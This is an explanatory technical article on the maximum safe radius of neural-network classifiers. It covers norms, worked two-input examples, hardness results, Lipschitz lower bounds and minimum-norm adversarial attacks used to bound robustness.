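# The maximum safe radius of a classifier input: definition, computation, and the cooperative and competitive games

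## What the maximum safe radius measures

The maximum safe radius of an input is the distance from that input to the nearest input that a classifier labels differently. It measures the classifier's robustness at that one input, since any change smaller than the radius leaves the label the same. If the radius around a photograph is tiny, a change too slight for a person to notice can alter the label. The idea applies to any program that sorts inputs into classes, though most work on it concerns neural networks, which compute their answers through layers of simple arithmetic with weights learned from examples.

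*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture of a traffic sign that a network labels "go right or straight". After a slight alteration, of size 0.88 in Euclidean distance, the same network labels it "go left or straight". The maximum safe radius at the original picture is therefore at most 0.88. It may be much smaller, because there could be a closer picture that the network also labels differently.

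### Scores, margins and norms

A classifier takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines a network's label this way. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, and the label stays the same as long as the margin is above zero. For example, scores of 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for "horse" give the label "cat" with a margin of 0.7.

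The margin alone is a poor measure of robustness because its size depends on the units of the scores. Wu and colleagues use probabilities, whereas Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, use the raw scores from which probabilities are computed. Converting raw scores to probabilities changes the margin but keeps the classes in the same order, so every input keeps its label. Distances between inputs also stay the same. The radius depends on how far the input has to move before the margin reaches zero.

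An adversarial example is an input near a given one that the classifier puts in a different class. For example, a simple classifier might label two-pixel images "dark" or "bright". Its score for "dark" is always 1.4, and its score for "bright" is the sum of the two pixels' brightnesses. The image (0.5, 0.5) scores 1.4 for "dark" and 1.0 for "bright", so its label is "dark" and its margin is 0.4. The image (0.8, 0.9) scores 1.7 for "bright" and gets that label. If (0.8, 0.9) counts as near (0.5, 0.5), it is an adversarial example for that image.

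Whether it counts as near depends on a norm, the rule for measuring a change. Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.9) changes the first number by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. The L1 norm adds up the changes and gives 0.7. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5. The L∞ norm keeps only the largest single change, 0.4. L0 counts the changed entries, here 2. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)

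The two classes tie wherever the brightnesses add up to 1.4. Those points form a straight line, the decision boundary, and the radius at (0.5, 0.5) is the distance to that line. The same line gives four different radii:

| Norm | What it measures | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.9) | Maximum safe radius at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Sum of the changes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.28 |
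| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| L0 | Number of changed entries | 2 | 1 |

In L∞, the smallest change that alters the classification raises both pixels by 0.2. In L0, it raises only one pixel, from 0.5 to just over 0.9. A radius therefore means very little without its norm, and the differences between norms grow with the number of pixels. Changing every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1.

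### The largest safe ball

All inputs within a given distance of an input form a ball around it. With two pixels, this ball is a disc in L2, a diamond in L1 and a square in L∞. The maximum safe radius is the radius at which the growing ball first touches the decision boundary. Every input strictly inside the ball then has the same label as the centre, and any larger ball would include an input with another label. This radius is also the smallest distance at which an adversarial example can lie, so "maximum safe" and "minimum adversarial" describe the same number. Wu and Kwiatkowska call the two descriptions dual.

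L0 distance counts the entries changed, so it is always a whole number, and the largest safe distance is one less than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest safe distance, which is the greatest number of entries for which no change alters the label. For the two-pixel image, that number would be 0, while the nearest adversarial example is at distance 1.

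One weak direction is enough to make the radius small, however safe the others are. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) shows how much less safe the worst direction can be than a typical one. It describes a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. The network labelled every training image correctly. Changes chosen to make it fail, with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images, so testing with random noise would have made the network look very robust.

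### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the Lipschitz constant

For a realistic network, nobody can read the radius off a diagram, so most published figures are bounds. An adversarial example found at some distance gives an upper bound, because the radius can't be larger than that distance. A proof that there are none within some distance gives a lower bound. If a search finds an adversarial example at 0.5 and a proof rules them out up to 0.1, the radius is between 0.1 and 0.5.

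Upper bounds are much easier to get than lower bounds. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that any attack method (a program that searches for adversarial examples) gives an upper bound when it succeeds. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, which is a claim about infinitely many inputs, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

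A weak search can make a network look robust. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples from the search method that Szegedy and colleagues had used. The retrained network looked more robust than the original when measured with that same method, but not when measured with a more accurate one. The upper bounds had risen because the old search was worse at finding adversarial examples on the new network, and the true radii may not have changed.

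Many lower bounds start from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a score can change per unit of distance the input moves. If a score has a Lipschitz constant of 3, moving the input by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.3. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes Lipschitz continuity as the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small changes in the input.

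The two-pixel classifier shows how such a limit gives a safe distance. Raising both pixels by 0.1 moves the input by 0.1 in L∞ and raises the "bright" score by 0.2, while the "dark" score doesn't change. The margin can fall by at most 2 per unit of L∞ distance, so a margin of 0.4 stays positive at any distance below 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. This is a lower bound on the radius, and here it equals the radius because the scores have the same slope everywhere. A neural network's scores are steeper in some places than in others, and a constant that holds everywhere has to allow for the steepest place, so the bound is usually smaller than the radius. Wu and colleagues note that the common types of network layer all have a Lipschitz constant, but that a tight one is difficult to estimate.

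Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. The score is not proven to be a lower bound, because it relies on a Lipschitz constant estimated from a sample of slopes. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) objects that the score is often incorrect.

### Where the idea and its names come from

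Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example", and their paper already contains the quantity. They looked for the smallest change, in L2, that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They called the function that returns the nearest such image "minimum distortion". They said that computing it exactly is hard in general, so they approximated it. Their distances, including the 0.058 above, are therefore upper bounds.

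Bastani and colleagues defined the distance and called it pointwise robustness. They measured it in L∞ and counted any other label as wrong. Two 2018 works from the universities of Oxford and Liverpool, with four authors in common, use the term "maximum safe radius". Ruan and colleagues define it as the radius of the largest safe ball. Wu and colleagues define it as the minimum distance to an adversarial example and approximate it using a game in which two players build the change to the input together.

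Other groups use different names for the maximum safe radius. Weng and colleagues call it the "minimum adversarial distortion", which *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shortens to "minimum distortion". In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) define a "local robustness radius", written ε*. The threshold is also called the "critical epsilon", because ε is the usual symbol for the size of a permitted change.

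Wu and colleagues use "pointwise robustness" for the general property that a label stays constant near an input, while Bastani and colleagues use it for the radius itself. In *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the "verified safe radius" is the distance that a particular verification program proves safe. For most such programs, this distance is only a lower bound on the maximum safe radius.

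### A number and a yes-or-no question

Much of the literature considers the narrower question of whether an input is robust at a given ε, meaning that no input within distance ε has a different label. Bastani and colleagues, for instance, set ε to 20 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, as a threshold below which a change should not affect how a person classifies the image.

An input is robust at every ε below its maximum safe radius and not robust at any ε above it. In L∞, for example, the two-pixel image is robust at 0.1 but not at 0.3. A test at a single ε provides much less information. Two images with radii of 0.11 and 0.9 both pass a test at 0.1, although the first only just passes. A single test may be enough for an engineer who knows the largest disturbance a sensor can produce, but the radius is much more useful for comparing two networks or finding fragile inputs.

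Answers to the yes-or-no robustness question can still be used to compute the maximum safe radius. A yes at distance ε makes ε a lower bound on the radius, and a no that comes with an adversarial example gives an upper bound. Elsaleh and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which repeats the question at different distances until the two bounds are as close as the user requires.

### What the number leaves out

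The radius is defined relative to the label the classifier assigns, whether or not that label is right. If a classifier labels a picture of a cat "dog", the picture can still have a large radius, which only means that nearby pictures are also labelled "dog". A classifier that gives every input the same label has no adversarial examples, so its radius is unlimited at every input.

A change of label may also be correct. The image (0.8, 0.9) is brighter than (0.5, 0.5), and a person might well agree with the new label. By the definition, it is still an adversarial example if it counts as near. Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, try to fix this by defining a safety risk as a disagreement between the network's decision and human perception. The risks they add include the "uncertainty example", an input that people find easy but on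 which the network is unsure. Such an input may keep its label, in which case the ordinary radius does not detect it.

Norms are also only a rough guide to what looks similar. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but changes every pixel from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which is the largest possible change under any of the four norms. Small rotations cause a similar problem. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) therefore measures distances in spaces other than the original pixel space. For video, Wu and Kwiatkowska similarly measure changes to the apparent motion between frames. In both cases the definition of the radius stays the same, but the radius measures a different kind of change.

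The radius at one input implies nothing about the radius at another. Ruan and colleagues summarise a network by its average radius over a set of test inputs. Bastani and colleagues prefer the fraction of inputs whose radius is ε or less, which they call adversarial frequency. Two networks can have the same average radius but very different adversarial frequencies. For example, a network with radii of 0.2 and 0.2 at two inputs has the same average as one with radii of 0.01 and 0.39, but at ε = 0.05 the first has an adversarial frequency of zero and the second has one half.

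## Stating the minimisation problem

Wu and colleagues write the search for the nearest adversarial example as a minimisation problem. They call the original input α and a changed input α′, and they write N(α) for the class that the network assigns to α. Every input is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and D is the set of all such lists. For a chosen wrong class c, a norm Lₖ and a search limit d, the radius is

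MSR(k, d, α, c) = min { ‖α − α′‖ₖ : α′ in D, N(α′) = c, ‖α − α′‖ₖ ≤ d }

The double bars stand for the size of the change in the chosen norm. If no input of class c lies within distance d, there is nothing to minimise over, so Wu and colleagues set the radius to d plus an arbitrary small amount, which means only that the radius is greater than d.

According to Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), the choice of d depends on what people can recognise. Once a change is so large that people no longer recognise the image, it makes little sense to require the network to classify it correctly.

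### A network with two inputs

The following network is small enough to solve by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its single hidden unit computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 0.9), where ReLU ("rectified linear unit") is the function that keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. The unit's output is the score for class B, and the score for class A is always 0.4. The margin of A over B is therefore

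m(x) = 0.4 − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 0.9)

The label is A when m is above 0 and B when m is 0 or less.

At the input α = (0.2, 0.3), the sum 2x₁ + x₂ is 0.7. The hidden unit outputs 0, the margin is 0.4 and the label is A. The label changes to B once the unit's output reaches 0.4, which happens on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.3. This line is the decision boundary, and reaching it from α requires raising 2x₁ + x₂ by 0.6.

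The smallest change that does this depends on the norm. In L1, it is best to change only x₁, because raising x₁ by one unit raises the sum by 2, while raising x₂ by one unit raises it by 1. Raising x₁ by 0.3 is enough. In L∞, only the largest change counts, so it is best to raise both entries by the same amount, and 0.2 is enough. In L2, the shortest path to a line is perpendicular to it, which here is the direction (2, 1). Moving by 0.12 × (2, 1) reaches the boundary, a distance of 0.12 × √5, or about 0.268.

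| Norm | Nearest adversarial example | Change from (0.2, 0.3) | Maximum safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |
| L2 | (0.44, 0.42) | (0.24, 0.12) | about 0.268 |
| L∞ | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 |

### The formula for a linear classifier

The same reasoning gives a formula for any linear classifier with two classes. Its margin has the form m(x) = b − w·x, where b is a constant, w is a list of weights and w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a change v to the input α lowers the margin by w·v, so the label changes once w·v equals m(α).

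Hölder's inequality limits how large w·v can be for a change of a given size:

w·v ≤ ‖w‖\* × ‖v‖

Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, which is the most that a change of size 1 can lower the margin. If L1 measures the change, the dual norm is the largest weight, ignoring signs. If L∞ measures the change, it is the sum of the weights, again ignoring signs. L2 is its own dual. Any change that alters the label must therefore have a size of at least m(α) / ‖w‖\*. For each of these norms some change achieves equality, so if the inputs can take any value, the radius is exactly

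MSR = m(α) / ‖w‖\*

With more than two classes, one applies the formula to each rival class in turn and takes the smallest result.

The two-input network is not linear, because its margin stays at 0.4 until 2x₁ + x₂ passes 0.9. But its margin reaches zero where the linear function 1.3 − 2x₁ − x₂ does, so the formula can use that function instead. The function's value at α is 0.6 and its weights are 2 and 1. Dividing 0.6 by the dual norm of the weights, which is 2 for L1, √5 for L2 and 3 for L∞, gives the radii in the table. Dividing the network's own margin of 0.4 by 3 would give only 0.133 in L∞. That distance is safe but smaller than the radius, because the margin is constant near α.

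### Comparing radii in different norms

For any change v to n entries, the sizes in the three norms satisfy ‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ √n·‖v‖₂ ≤ n·‖v‖∞. This holds for every adversarial example, so it also holds for the smallest distances, as long as the search limit is large enough not to interfere:

MSR∞ ≤ MSR₂ ≤ MSR₁ ≤ √n·MSR₂ ≤ n·MSR∞

For the two-input network, the inequalities are 0.2 ≤ 0.268 ≤ 0.3 ≤ 0.379 ≤ 0.4. The limits become very loose when n is large. With 784 pixels, the L1 radius can be anywhere from 1 to 784 times the L∞ radius.

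The choice of norm can even change which of two networks is more robust. Suppose another network labels an input B when x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.86. At (0.2, 0.3), its radii are 0.36 in L1, about 0.255 in L2 and 0.18 in L∞. It is more robust than the first network in L1 but less robust in the other two norms. Comparing two networks therefore requires measuring their radii in the same norm.

L0 differs more from L1, L2 and L∞ than they do from each other, because it counts changed entries. Doubling a change doubles its size in the other three norms but leaves the number of changed entries the same. Wu and colleagues exclude L0 from their guarantees. *FocusBranch* (2026), which describes a verification program for L0, counts pixels instead of entries and allows changes to between 3 and 6 pixels. Each pixel in a colour image has three entries, so a limit of 3 pixels allows changes to up to 9 entries.

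The right norm depends on the disturbance that the user expects. Wu suggests counting changed entries when the disturbance is a speck of mud on a traffic sign, since the speck covers a fixed number of pixels however dark it is. L∞ fits better for a change in lighting, which shifts all the pixels by about the same amount.

### The other choices in the definition

The targeted radius for one wrong class does not limit how close the other wrong classes can be. Suppose the nearest image that a network labels "stop" is at distance 3, and the nearest one that it labels "no entry" is at distance 0.5. The targeted radius for "stop" is 3, but a change of size 0.5 can alter the label. The untargeted radius covers every wrong class, so it is the smallest of the targeted radii. For a traffic-sign network with 43 classes, it is the minimum of 42 targeted radii. The two-input network has only one wrong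 class, so its targeted and untargeted radii are the same.

Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove that the untargeted radius can be computed with fewer conditions. An input belongs to class c only if c's score is at least as high as every other score, but it is enough to find the nearest point where c ties with the original class, then take the minimum distance over all other classes c. A third class might score higher than both at the nearest tie, so that point might not belong to c. In that case, the third class must have already tied with the original class somewhere on the straight line from the input to that point. This earlier tie is closer to the input, so the minimum over all classes is still correct. The argument requires continuous scores and an original class that starts strictly ahead of the others. Using only the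 tie condition can make a single targeted radius too small.

The permitted range of inputs also affects the radius. If the boundary of the two-input network were 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.5, the linear formula would give an L1 radius of 0.9, with the nearest adversarial example at (1.1, 0.3). But x₁ cannot exceed 1, so the smallest permitted change raises x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0.5, an L1 distance of 1.0. If the boundary were 2x₁ + x₂ = 3.5, no permitted input would reach it, so there would be no adversarial examples. Alexandr and colleagues let inputs take any real value, which can make the radius smaller but never larger. For images, values outside the permitted range don't correspond to any picture.

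Whether a nearest adversarial example exists depends on how the classifier breaks ties. The two-input network labels inputs exactly on the boundary B, so (0.5, 0.3) is an adversarial example at L1 distance 0.3. If ties went to A, there would be adversarial examples at every L1 distance slightly above 0.3 but none at 0.3, so there would be no nearest one. The radius would still be 0.3, but it would be an infimum rather than a minimum.

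Defining the radius as that of the largest safe ball, as Xu and colleagues do, has the opposite problem if the ball includes its surface. When ties go to B, every ball with a radius below 0.3 is safe but the ball of radius 0.3 is not, so there is no largest safe ball. The difference between the largest safe distance and the smallest adversarial distance has little practical importance. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that the two are practically equal in theory. In their experiments, the two differ by at least 0.002 because the tested distances are 0.002 apart.

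The formula of Wu and colleagues gives a radius even to inputs that the network already misclassifies. Wu's thesis defines an adversarial example more narrowly. The network and a person must agree on the original input's class, and the person must still see the same class after the change. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) also requires the network to classify the original correctly.

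*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) reports that correctly classified inputs have much larger radii than misclassified ones, so leaving out the misclassified inputs raises the average radius. The paper proposes using the difference in radii to detect inputs that a network has probably misclassified.

### Why the problem is hard for a deep network

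In the two-input network, the inputs with label B fill one side of a line. This set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Minimising the distance to α over a convex set is easy, because a search that keeps moving closer to α cannot get stuck before it reaches the closest point in the set.

Adding a second hidden unit can change this. Suppose the score for B also includes ReLU(0.65 − 2x₁ − x₂). The new unit outputs 0 at α, so the margin there is still 0.4. But the score for B now also reaches 0.4 wherever 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.25, near the corner (0, 0). Class B now has two separate regions, with class A between them. The nearest adversarial example in L∞ is now (0.05, 0.15), at distance 0.15. A search that starts in the old region would still stop at (0.4, 0.5) and return 0.2, because no small step from there leads to a closer input of class B.

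A deep network can have a huge number of such regions. Each ReLU unit either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the scores are linear and the minimisation is easy. But a network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of states, and the nearest adversarial example could belong to any of them.

Bosman and colleagues state that deciding whether an input is robust at a given ε is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means a proposed adversarial example is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly on every network. According to *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness*, Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that computing the radius itself is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

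One way to see the difficulty is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions on variables that are either true or false, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Deciding whether some assignment meets all the conditions is a well-known NP-complete problem. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and build a network whose margin for class A is a sum of penalties:

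- For each variable, the penalty is xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1). It is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between.
- For the condition above, the penalty is ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). If the variables are all 0 or 1, it is 0 when they meet the condition and 1 when they don't.

The margin is zero exactly at the solutions of the puzzle, and ties go to class B. The input whose entries are all ½ has label A, and every permitted input lies within L∞ distance ½ of it. An adversarial example therefore exists within that distance exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for computing the radius would also solve every such puzzle quickly. This is a worst-case result, and the radius is much easier to compute for some networks.

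Much recent work fixes the distance and minimises the margin, whereas the original formulation finds the smallest distance at which the margin reaches zero. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, look for the smallest margin over all inputs within distance ε and all rival classes. If that margin is positive, the input is robust at ε. In the original two-input network, the smallest margin within L∞ distance 0.1 is 0.3, at (0.3, 0.4), so α is robust at 0.1. At distance 0.2, the smallest margin is 0. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, describe this version as generally intractable too, because the ReLU units make it non-convex.

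The difficulty also arises without ReLU. Alexandr and colleagues study networks whose scores are polynomials, which have smooth boundaries. At the nearest boundary point in L2, the change to the input must be perpendicular to the boundary, just as the change (0.24, 0.12) in the two-input network is a multiple of (2, 1). On a curved boundary, many other points can meet the same condition without being the nearest, so an exact method has to find them all and compare their distances. The upper limit on the number of solutions to the full set of conditions, counting complex ones, grows exponentially with the number of variables.

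### From one input to a whole model

Wu calls the mean radius over a test set the expected maximum safe radius and warns that it is only an empirical indication, which guarantees nothing about the dataset as a whole. The mean also depends on the search limit d, because an input whose radius is "greater than d" counts as roughly d, even if its true radius is much larger.

In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly against averages. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label the network gives most often. The more often the copies agree, the larger the L2 distance within which the smoothed classifier's label provably stays the same. This distance is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's radius. Researchers commonly average it over a test set, counting misclassified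 inputs as zero.

Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The constant classifier has the higher average with 50 noisy copies per input (0.565 against 0.544), the lower average with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher average again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909) and with any larger number.

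The average also rises with improvements on inputs that are already easy. Raising the share of correct noisy copies from 99% to 99.9% increases an input's certified radius by about as much as raising it from 0 to 76%. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with better averages did worse on hard inputs than plain training with noise. They recommend dropping the average and using the whole distribution of these shares. Their results concern certified radii under smoothing, but an average of exact radii can also hide fragile inputs.

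Bosman and colleagues studied the whole distribution of radii for 12 networks trained on handwritten digits. They estimated the L∞ radius at up to 100 training images and 100 test images per network, leaving out misclassified images. For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Such a distribution has a long tail of large values, so its mean is higher than the radius of a typical image. However, *Input Validation for Neural Networks* had reported that approximate radii can follow an ordinary bell curve, and most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples did not follow the log-normal pattern.

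They found no significant difference between the radii at training and test images, which suggests that a distribution measured on one sample gives some information about new inputs. But a single distribution can hide differences between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the distributions for different digits in most cases, so a network may be much easier to fool on one digit than on another.

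Computing distributions takes a lot of processor time. With ordinary binary search, Bosman and colleagues needed an average of nearly three hours for each training image and network. For the larger networks they tested on colour photographs and traffic signs, exact verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions.

The computation required helps explain why many studies instead report robust accuracy at a fixed ε. This is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose label stays the same under every change of size up to ε. It corresponds to a single point on the distribution of radii. Bosman and colleagues object that someone has to choose ε in advance, often without knowing what size of change is acceptable.

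Robust accuracy is usually known only to within a range. The share of inputs that a program can prove robust is a lower bound, and the share that survives attacks is an upper bound. In one example on handwritten digits, Maleki and Adibi raised the proven share from 22% to 36% by combining two verification programs. The upper bound was 48%, so the true robust accuracy was between 36% and 48%. The network had not changed, but a reader who saw only the two proven shares might have thought it had become more robust.

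The proven share can also depend on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports large differences between networks trained from different seeds. Comparing one trained network with another may therefore reveal little about the methods that produced them.

Some training methods are designed to make robustness easier to prove. Melis and colleagues combine adversarial training with a penalty based on provable bounds, and report a proven share up to 5.4 percentage points higher than with a competing training objective. They note that networks trained only on adversarial examples often resist attacks well but are hard to verify. A higher proven share can therefore mean larger radii, easier proofs, or both.

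## Bounding the radius from above and below

Computing the exact maximum safe radius takes too long for most networks used in practice, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds on it instead. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) shows how misleading an upper bound from a weak attack can be.

Carlini and Wagner's main example is defensive distillation, a training method that fits a second network to the class probabilities of a first. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. With their new attacks, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

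### Attacks as minimisation

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Standard optimisation methods cannot handle the condition on the label directly, because the label jumps from one class to another and gives no sign of progress in between. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a penalty. For a target class t, they choose a function f that is 0 or less exactly when the network assigns class t, and they minimise

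‖v‖ + c × f(α + v)

where v is the change to the input α and c is a positive constant. In the version they found most effective, f is the highest score of any other class minus the score of t, or 0 if that difference is negative. For the two-input network with target B, f is simply the margin, cut off at 0.

The constant c weights the penalty against the distance. In L1 with c = 1, the objective is 0.4 at the original input (0.2, 0.3), all of it penalty, and 0.3 at (0.5, 0.3), all of it distance, so the minimum is at the nearest adversarial example. With c = 0.5, the objective at the original input falls to 0.2, and the minimum is there instead. If c is very large, the distance term has little influence, and the search can reach the target class at an adversarial example far from the input.

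Carlini and Wagner therefore used the smallest c that produced an adversarial example. They found it with 20 rounds of binary search, running 10,000 optimisation steps in each. For 70% of images, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best that any c gave, and for 98% it was within 30%. The choice of f mattered more, since the best and worst of the seven functions they tried differed in quality by a factor of three. They also rounded every altered image to the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store, because rounding can undo a very small change.

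Other attacks need no c. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, treat the scores as linear around the current point, which turns the decision boundary into a flat surface. The distance to that surface is the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient (its list of slopes, one for each input entry), as in the formula for linear classifiers. The attack, called FAB, then repeats these steps:

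1. It moves to the surface, aiming partly at the point closest to where it is and partly at the point closest to the original input.
2. If the label has changed, it records the distance and goes a tenth of the way back towards the original input.
3. It computes a new flat surface from the new point.

In this way the search follows the boundary while getting closer to the original input.

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*) also follows the boundary, but by a simpler rule. It keeps a limit ε on the size of the change. At each step, it moves in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, then cuts the change back to size ε. It reduces ε if the label has changed and increases it otherwise. These adjustments get smaller over time, so the point crosses the boundary back and forth in ever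 smaller steps as it moves towards a local optimum. The attack works in L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

All these attacks return a distance for each image, so one run estimates robust accuracy at every ε. An attack designed for a single ε needs a separate run for each value.

### When the gradient is zero

On the two-input network, a search that uses only the slopes at α = (0.2, 0.3) finds no adversarial example, although the L∞ radius is 0.2. The hidden unit outputs 0 at α and after any L∞ change smaller than about 0.067, so the margin stays at exactly 0.4 in that region and its gradient is zero. In the Carlini–Wagner form, a small move therefore increases the distance without reducing the penalty, whatever the value of c. With c = 1 in L1, the objective rises from 0.4 to 0.5 as x₁ goes from 0.2 to 0.3, then falls to 0.3 at x₁ = 0.5. FAB and Fast Minimum-Norm both divide by the size of the gradient,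 which is impossible here.

The usual remedy is to restart the search from other points. FAB begins its first run at the original input and later runs at random points nearby. With a search limit of 0.4, it would draw those points at distance 0.2 from α. If it draws them evenly around the square at that distance, three in eight lie beyond the flat region, and from there the gradient points to the true boundary. The chance that ten such starts all fail is about 1%.

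Fast Minimum-Norm can instead start from an input that already has another label, such as (0.9, 0.9). It limits the change in each entry to ε and uses binary search to find the smallest ε at which the label is still B. In this example, that ε is 0.2, so the first stage of the attack already finds the radius. On a large network, different starting points can lead to different local optima, so the result is only an upper bound.

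Trained networks can also be almost flat. Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient of a penalty based on class probabilities. It averaged about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the search away from the original image was therefore about a million times too large once the search reached the boundary. Penalties based on raw scores avoid this problem.

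### How much attacks differ on the same networks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on networks for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. The reference for each image was the smallest distance that any attack found, and an attack that matched it on every image would score 100.

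In L2 on CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from 92.9 for the best attack to 22.6 for the worst. One program found adversarial examples for only 38% of the images, even with no limit on the distance. Two implementations of the same attack scored 95.9 and 36.2 in L2 on ImageNet, and Cinà and colleagues noticed that they minimised different functions by default. An upper bound can depend heavily on the choice of software library. The reference distances are only the best upper bounds known, so even a score of 100 would not mean that an attack had found the true radii.

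No single attack was best on every image, which is a reason to combine several. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined minimum-norm attacks and compared the combinations with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that tests one ε at a time. On one ImageNet network, at an L2 distance of 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the new combination left 15.5%. Part of the improvement came from extra computation, since the combination was allowed 12,000 passes per image and AutoAttack used about 2,200. With 4,000 passes, the combination reached 16.8%. In L∞ there was almost no difference, with AutoAttack better by an average of 0.2 percentage points on the 13 networks held out for testing.

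More computation can only lower an upper bound. Scionis and colleagues use this to save time when they compare a new network with an established one. If the new network's robust accuracy after 4,000 passes is already lower at every ε than the established network's after 12,000, they reject the new network, because further attacks can't improve its result. However, this does not prove that the established network is more robust, because its true radii may be much smaller than the distances the attacks found.

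### The Lipschitz certificate

The simplest lower bound needs the margin at one point and a limit on how fast it can fall. If K is a Lipschitz constant of the margin in the chosen norm, then every input x satisfies

m(x) ≥ m(α) − K × ‖x − α‖

The right-hand side is positive whenever the distance from α to x is less than m(α) / K. No input that close can have a different label, so

MSR ≥ m(α) / K

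In the two-input network, the margin is either flat or falls at rates 2 and 1 in the two entries, so K is the dual norm of the weights (2, 1).

| Norm | K | Certified distance | Maximum safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 | 0.3 |
| L2 | √5 | 0.4 / √5 ≈ 0.179 | about 0.268 |
| L∞ | 3 | 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.133 | 0.2 |

Each certified distance is two thirds of the true radius, because the margin stays flat for the first third of the way to the boundary.

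A constant that holds only near α would also work, as long as the certified distance stays within the region where the constant holds. Such a constant doesn't help here, because any L∞ ball with a radius above 0.067 includes points where the margin falls at the full rate.

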